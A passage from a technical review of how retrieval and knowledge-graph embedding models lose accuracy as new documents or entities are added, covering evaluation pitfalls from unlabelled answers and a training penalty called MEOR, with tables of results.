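All four newer models also lose between 35% and 47% of their recall. The two with more dimensions lose the most. This doesn't contradict the theory, which holds everything else fixed, but it makes the number of dimensions a poor guide to which model will lose the least recall as the index grows. A buyer who tested on a small index would have chosen E5 or Jina V3, but those two rank third and last at 100 million passages.

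The loss from compression is also harder to see in small indexes. Snowflake V1 lost only 1.4 points at 10,000 passages when it stored one bit per dimension instead of a full number, but it lost 18.5 points at 100 million.

When documents are similar, search quality declines more steeply for some models than for others as the collection grows. *FormBench* (2026) tests search in patents on chemical and other formulations, where many passages differ only in detail. As the number of competing passages grew from about 23,000 to 749,000, nDCG@10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.341 to 0.063 for Voyage-3.5, a commercial model. It fell from 0.518 to 0.285 for the open Qwen3 model and from 0.746 to 0.512 for a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned for the task. Finding the right subject is often enough in a small index, but a model searching a large one must tell near-identical passages apart. The type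 of retriever may also matter. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) reports a larger drop for dense than for generative retrieval as the collection grows.

### New documents that correctly answer old queries

A lower score after the collection grows doesn't always mean worse results. Suppose the labelled answer to a query ranks second, and then a new page that answers the question equally well takes first place. The labelled answer falls to third and its reciprocal rank drops from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the person searching now finds a correct answer at the top. Most MS MARCO queries have a single labelled passage even when others also answer the query, so testing on the full index can overstate the loss.

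Knowledge graphs have the same problem with true facts that nobody has recorded, such as Norway's location in the earlier example. The problem is probably larger in text search, because any number of documents can contain the same answer. For example, three of the datasets in *Query Drift Compensation* draw on Wikipedia, so a shared index would probably contain several passages that answer the same question, with only one of them labeled.

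Two of the experiments above show that missing labels can't explain the whole loss. Strings of random letters, which are never correct answers, displaced right passages for every dense model. *BrowseComp-Plus* also had language models use the retrievers to answer the questions, a test that needs no document labels because it scores the answers themselves. With Qwen3-Embed-8B as the retriever, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% after the expansion, and SearchR1-32B's fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. If the added documents had mostly been good answers without labels, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

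LongEval, a shared task for search systems, provides data from real collections that change over time. In its 2025 edition, 19 teams took part, and the documents, queries and relevance labels all changed (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025, *LongEval at CLEF 2025*). The web search labels come from clicks on Qwant, a French search engine, and are sparse. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reports an average of one highly relevant document per query in an early version of the collection.

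Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Query Rewriting to Use Historical Relevance Feedback*, scored LongEval systems on queries that recur over time, once counting every unlabelled document as wrong and once removing unlabelled documents from the ranking first. The table shows nDCG@10 for BM25 and two neural rankers in July 2022.

| Ranker | Unlabelled documents count as wrong | Unlabelled documents deleted |
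|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.155 | 0.471 |
| ColBERT | 0.198 | 0.402 |
| monoT5 | 0.202 | 0.405 |

BM25 ranks last by one method and first by the other. Neither column gives the true quality, because deleting unlabelled documents also deletes wrong answers, which make up most of the competition. The comparison shows that the treatment of missing labels can matter more than the difference between systems. It covers all unlabelled documents, old and new, so it doesn't show how much the new ones alone distort a forgetting score.

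Labels on old documents also go out of date when the text changes. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues found that about 40% of the documents that stayed in the collection kept the same text, while around half changed considerably. In one of their examples, a page offering bird songs as ringtones later offers only chart music. A system should then stop returning the page for the query "bird song", but a test that uses the old label would count this as forgetting.

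Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* that added documents can't be assessed without new labels. But new labels also change the set of right answers, which makes the scores before and after hard to compare. TREC-COVID, a search task on the growing literature about the pandemic, collected new judgments in each of five rounds. According to *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), the organisers also dropped labels for papers that had left the collection, because systems could no longer return them. From the second round on, before scoring a query, they removed every paper already judged for it, since participants had seen those judgments. The scores therefore cover only newly judged papers and don't show whether a system still found its old answers.

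The number of correct answers without a label depends on how thoroughly people looked for them. For *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), assessors read previously unjudged documents for 50 search topics. They found 158 relevant ones, an average of about three per topic, but none for 18 topics. That collection was not growing. Its original assessors had judged many documents per topic, so a collection with one label per query surely misses more.

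A forgetting test needs new labels for only a small part of the collection. Only new documents that rank above the labelled answer can lower its rank, so an assessor can skip the rest. If the score counts only the first ten places, the assessor has at most ten documents to read per query. The tester then removes the correct ones from the ranking, as the filter does for known facts in a graph, and leaves the wrong ones in. The old answer's corrected rank falls between its rank in the past pool and its rank in the current pool.

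## Training a model to resist newly added candidates

Scoring a model against all current candidates measures how much accuracy it loses when new ones are added. To reduce this loss, Ren and colleagues added a training penalty that stops new candidates from scoring too far above the answers to old queries. On the ENTITY graph, the penalty removed about 15% of the accuracy loss caused by new candidates, and the model learned the new candidates no worse than it did without the penalty.

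### Why protecting old vectors isn't enough

Freezing old vectors, as FastKGE does, doesn't control where new ones end up. Penalties on movement don't either, because they measure how far a vector has moved from its earlier position, and a new entity has none. For example, BAKE, the method of Li and colleagues, stores a precision for every number in a vector, raises that precision with each update, and multiplies the penalty for changing the number by it. A new entity starts at a random position with a small precision, so the penalty hardly affects it.

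Replay trains the model on old queries again, which could teach it to score newcomers lower on those queries. But training compares each fact with only a few random wrong answers, ten in Ren and colleagues' runs. ENTITY has 5,817 entities after the first update, so one pass over a replayed fact has at most about a 1 in 580 chance of including any particular newcomer. Pons and colleagues reviewed the techniques in twelve graph methods and found that these techniques mainly target drift. They call for training objectives or architectures that resist interference, or other ways of handling the growing list at test time.

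Where a new vector starts also matters. LKGE starts a new entity where its own facts fit best, which is how Italy could land beside France in the earlier example. Wewer, Lemmerich and Cochez (2021), in *Updating Embeddings for Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, compared this with starting at the average of all entity vectors, using an artificial graph with twenty snapshots. The best-fit start gave a better mean rank, but its Hits@10 fell much faster. Their explanation is that vectors starting at the average lie too far from most others to disturb them, while best-fit vectors are "likely to be mistaken for correct predictions". They then briefly trained the new vectors against corrupted triples, keeping everything else fixed. This raised Hits@10 for both starts but worsened the mean rank of the best-fit one.

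### The penalty, step by step

Ren and colleagues' method, Matched Excess-Outranker Regularization (MEOR), adds a term to the loss of an existing continual learner and acts only on replayed old queries. Suppose the query is (Paris, capital of, ?), the answer is France, and the latest update has added Italy and many other entities.

First, MEOR computes how far each newcomer e scores above the old answer:

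z(e) = (score of e − score of the old answer) / τ.

The comparison leaves out known correct answers. The divisor τ is the interquartile range of the scores of up to 256 old entities, picked without looking at their scores. Dividing by τ makes gaps comparable between queries, since a lead of 0.5 is large when most scores lie within 1 of each other and small when they spread over 20. Training treats τ as a constant, so the model can't shrink the scaled gaps by spreading out its scores.

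Next, MEOR combines the gaps of all n newcomers into one number:

U = (1/β) × ln[(1/n) × Σ e^(β × max(0, z(e)))], with β = 5.

Training uses U instead of a simpler count of the new candidates that score above the correct answer, because a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. U is zero if no new candidate scores above the correct answer, and otherwise never exceeds the largest gap. For example, four new candidates with gaps of −1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 give a U of 0.36. In training, the candidate with the gap of 0.6 then gets about 81% of the weight, and the one with 0.2 gets about 11%.

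Because U averages over all newcomers, a single small overshoot barely affects it in a large update. Each ENTITY update adds 2,908 entities. If only one of them is above the answer, with a gap of 0.6, U is 0.0013, although that newcomer may have pushed the answer from first place to second and halved its reciprocal rank. With a gap of 2, U would be 0.43. The penalty therefore responds mostly when newcomers are far above the answer or when many are above it at once.

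Some competition is normal, since old entities also outrank correct answers. MEOR estimates the normal amount by pairing each newcomer with an old entity that has about as many facts and appears in the same relations in the same roles. Comparing newcomers with arbitrary old entities would mix the effect of being new with the effect of, for example, having few facts. If no old entity matches on both facts and relations, MEOR matches only the number of facts, and if that fails too, it picks any old entity. The pairing ignores scores. MEOR draws four such sets of old entities, computes U for each and averages the results.

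The penalty is the squared excess, averaged over the replayed queries:

L = average of max(0, U_new − U_old)².

If the four old sets give 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, U_old is their mean, 0.175. New candidates with a U of 0.36 exceed this by 0.185, so the penalty is 0.185², or about 0.034. There is no penalty if their U is 0.175 or less. Comparing them with each old set separately would still penalize new candidates at 0.175, because two of the four values are lower. Squaring the excess keeps the penalty small at first and makes it grow faster as the excess increases. The total loss is the learner's own loss plus λL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

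MEOR scores every newly added candidate and four matched sets of the same size. On ENTITY, this takes about 14,800 scores per replayed query, slightly more than scoring every entity in the final graph would take.

### Eight paired runs on ENTITY

The main experiment used ComplEx with 200 complex numbers per vector. At each update the model made one pass over the new facts, with at most 2,048 old facts for replay, and all old vectors stayed frozen. Ren and colleagues ran every method eight times. In each run, the methods shared the same starting vectors, order of facts, replay sample and random wrong answers, so small differences between methods are meaningful.

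They tested old queries against both the current pool and the "old universe", meaning all candidates known before the latest update. The last column gives the MRR on queries whose correct answer is a newly added candidate.

| Method | Old queries, current pool | Old queries, old universe | Gap | Newcomers as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay alone | 0.0830 | 0.1199 | 0.0369 | 0.1700 |
| MEOR | 0.0887 | 0.1201 | 0.0314 | 0.1715 |
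| MEOR with unmatched old entities | 0.0842 | 0.1200 | 0.0358 | 0.1698 |
| MEOR with the largest gap only | 0.0836 | 0.1200 | 0.0364 | 0.1695 |
| Score calibration | 0.0816 | not recorded | not recorded | 0.1753 |

MEOR raised the MRR on old queries by 0.0057 over replay alone, with a gain in all eight runs. Only 0.0002 of that gain appears against the old universe, so a researcher who left out the latest newcomers would have concluded that MEOR has almost no effect. The past pool would show even less of the gain. With frozen vectors, facts from the first snapshot get exactly the same past-pool score with or without MEOR.

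The penalty reliably raises the current-pool score, but only by 7%, and 85% of the gap remains. The models are also weak. Their old-universe MRR is about 0.12, whereas the tuned ComplEx model that Pons and colleagues trained reached 0.354 on the first ENTITY snapshot. The two figures cover different mixes of facts, so the comparison is rough. A stronger model might gain more or less from the penalty.

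Ren and colleagues' gap of 0.0369 can't be compared with the interference of 0.153 calculated from Pons and colleagues' scores for FastKGE on the first snapshot. The gap covers the candidates added in one update at a time, averaged over four updates, while the FastKGE figure covers all 11,632 entities added after that snapshot.

Ren and colleagues' old-universe score should have risen more than it did. Candidates added in the first update join the old universe at the second, and their vectors no longer change. Any benefit to first-snapshot answers should therefore carry over into later old-universe scores. Perhaps most of the gain came in the last update, or each update started from the same model. The cause is unclear because the paper reports only averages over the updates.

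### Which parts of the method matter

Two controls in the table each change one part of MEOR. Penalising only the largest gap gained 0.0006 over replay, about a tenth of MEOR's gain. Comparing new entities with unmatched old ones gained 0.0012.

Two further changes reduced the gain by less. Shuffling which matched set belongs to which query reduced it by 0.0008, and dropping the comparison with old entities reduced it by 0.0011. A plain smooth penalty on newcomers ranked above the answer therefore achieves about four fifths of the gain. Comparing newcomers with unmatched old entities did worse than making no comparison, possibly because random old entities include well-connected ones with high scores, which would switch the penalty off when it was needed.

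Score calibration adjusts the scores of new entities after training, much as BiC does for new classes. It multiplies the scores by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 and adds an offset, with separate values for each update, relation and query direction. Ren and colleagues chose the values on validation data when the entities were added and kept them for later updates. They considered only corrections that lowered the new entities' MRR by at most 0.005, and chose the one that worked best for old queries.

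On the test data, calibrated scores did slightly worse than replay alone on old queries and better on newcomers. Calibration could have left the scores unchanged, so the corrections that helped on validation data evidently didn't carry over to the test data. BiC's correction worked because training had inflated the new classes' scores as a group. In a graph, an entity may compete with the answers to some queries for a relation but not others, and a single shift for the whole group applies the same correction to all of these queries.

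### Other graphs and learners

Ren and colleagues also added MEOR to five learners on two slowly growing graphs, FBInc-S and FBInc-L. Both graphs start with 2,909 entities. FBInc-S gains about 10 per update and FBInc-L about 100. The table shows the change in MRR from adding MEOR.

| Learner | FBInc-S, old queries | FBInc-S, newcomers | FBInc-L, old queries | FBInc-L, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
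| Replay, ComplEx | +0.0026 | −0.0004 | +0.0026 | −0.0008 |
| Replay, DistMult | +0.0022 | −0.0002 | +0.0023 | −0.0003 |
| Replay, TransE | +0.0020 | −0.0001 | +0.0021 | −0.0002 |
| LKGE, TransE | +0.0023 | −0.0012 | +0.0026 | −0.0015 |
| incDE, TransE | +0.0029 | −0.0010 | +0.0032 | −0.0014 |

Performance on old queries improved in all ten settings, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. But Ren and colleagues give only the differences, so the share of the interference that MEOR removed is unknown. It is also odd that adding ten times as many new candidates made almost no difference to the gain.

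On WN-CKGE, a graph of word meanings that grows from 24,567 to 40,943 entities, MEOR never switched on. In a check of 64 replayed queries, new entities never exceeded the level of the matched old entities. They may still have lowered the ranks of old answers, because adding two thirds more candidates can push many answers down even if each new entity competes no harder than an old entity of the same kind. MEOR is designed to leave this ordinary competition uncorrected, just as a comparison with joint retraining excludes the loss that also occurs under retraining.

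### The risk to correct newcomers

Ranking every new candidate last would eliminate interference. On ENTITY, it would raise the replay model's score on old queries from 0.0830 to 0.1199, but the model would be useless for any question whose answer is new. A method that reduces interference therefore needs to be tested separately on such questions.

Ren and colleagues required that MRR on newcomers fall by no more than 0.005, judged by the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. MEOR met this requirement in all eleven settings. Newcomer MRR rose by 0.0015 on ENTITY and fell slightly in the other ten settings, where the lowest bound was −0.0029. However, the margin is generous because it is almost as large as MEOR's gain on ENTITY and larger than any gain in the other settings. A method could therefore pass while losing more on newcomers than it gains on old answers. With LKGE on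 FBInc-L, the loss on newcomers was more than half the gain on old queries.

An average can also hide harm to rare entities. Ren and colleagues warn that a badly configured penalty could favour established entities and delay the recognition of new facts or underrepresented entities. Their newcomer score weights all queries within an update and direction equally, so entities with many facts dominate it. *From Shared Patterns to Individual Evidence* (2026), a paper on graphs with dated facts, adds a second MRR that weights each answer entity equally, however often it appears. Calculating this second MRR for MEOR would show whether its small losses fall mainly on entities with few facts.

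### Other methods from 2025 and 2026

*Improving Continual Learning of Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Informed Initialization* (Pons, Bilalli and Queralt, 2025) changes where new vectors start. A new film, for example, starts at the average position of the films already in the graph, with optional random noise. Training then moves the new vectors less and disturbs the old ones less. With replay on FBInc-L, this raised the final MRR from 0.186 to 0.270 compared with a random start. Hits@3 on the original facts averaged 93% of its starting value over the updates, instead of 72%. For incDE, which already protects old vectors, the MRR rose only from 0.301 to 0.308.

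These gains are much larger than MEOR's on the same graph, but the method is designed to address drift and training speed. The test ranks all entities in the graph, so the results should reflect interference as well as drift, but Pons, Bilalli and Queralt don't separate the two. Initializing a new film among the old films could even increase interference, since it competes with them as an answer.

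Image classifiers can be trained with similar penalties. Nie and colleagues point out that replay alone doesn't force old and new classes apart. They add a loss that pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, using real features for new classes and generated ones for old.

Yin, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, penalise the strongest new class directly. Their models learn from five images per new class, and generated images stand in for the old classes. For each of these old images, the penalty is

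max(0, highest new-class score − score of the right old class + 0.1).

This resembles the version of MEOR that uses only the largest gap, but it has no reference, so it applies even when a new class competes no harder than an old one. A matching term protects the new classes by penalising old classes that score too close to the correct new class. MEOR has no such term and relies on the learner's ordinary loss to teach the new entities.

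The whole method, with carefully selected generated images, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.1% to 86.9%. When Yin and colleagues left out the selection and kept only the two penalties and an improved starting point for new classes, the gain shrank to 2.4 points. On CUB200, the bird photographs, average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 64.6%. The harmonic mean of the final accuracies on the first ten classes and on all later ones fell from 79.8% to 9.2%, so one of the two must have dropped below 10%. It was almost certainly the first ten classes, because the later ones make up 95% of the test and overall accuracy didn't collapse.
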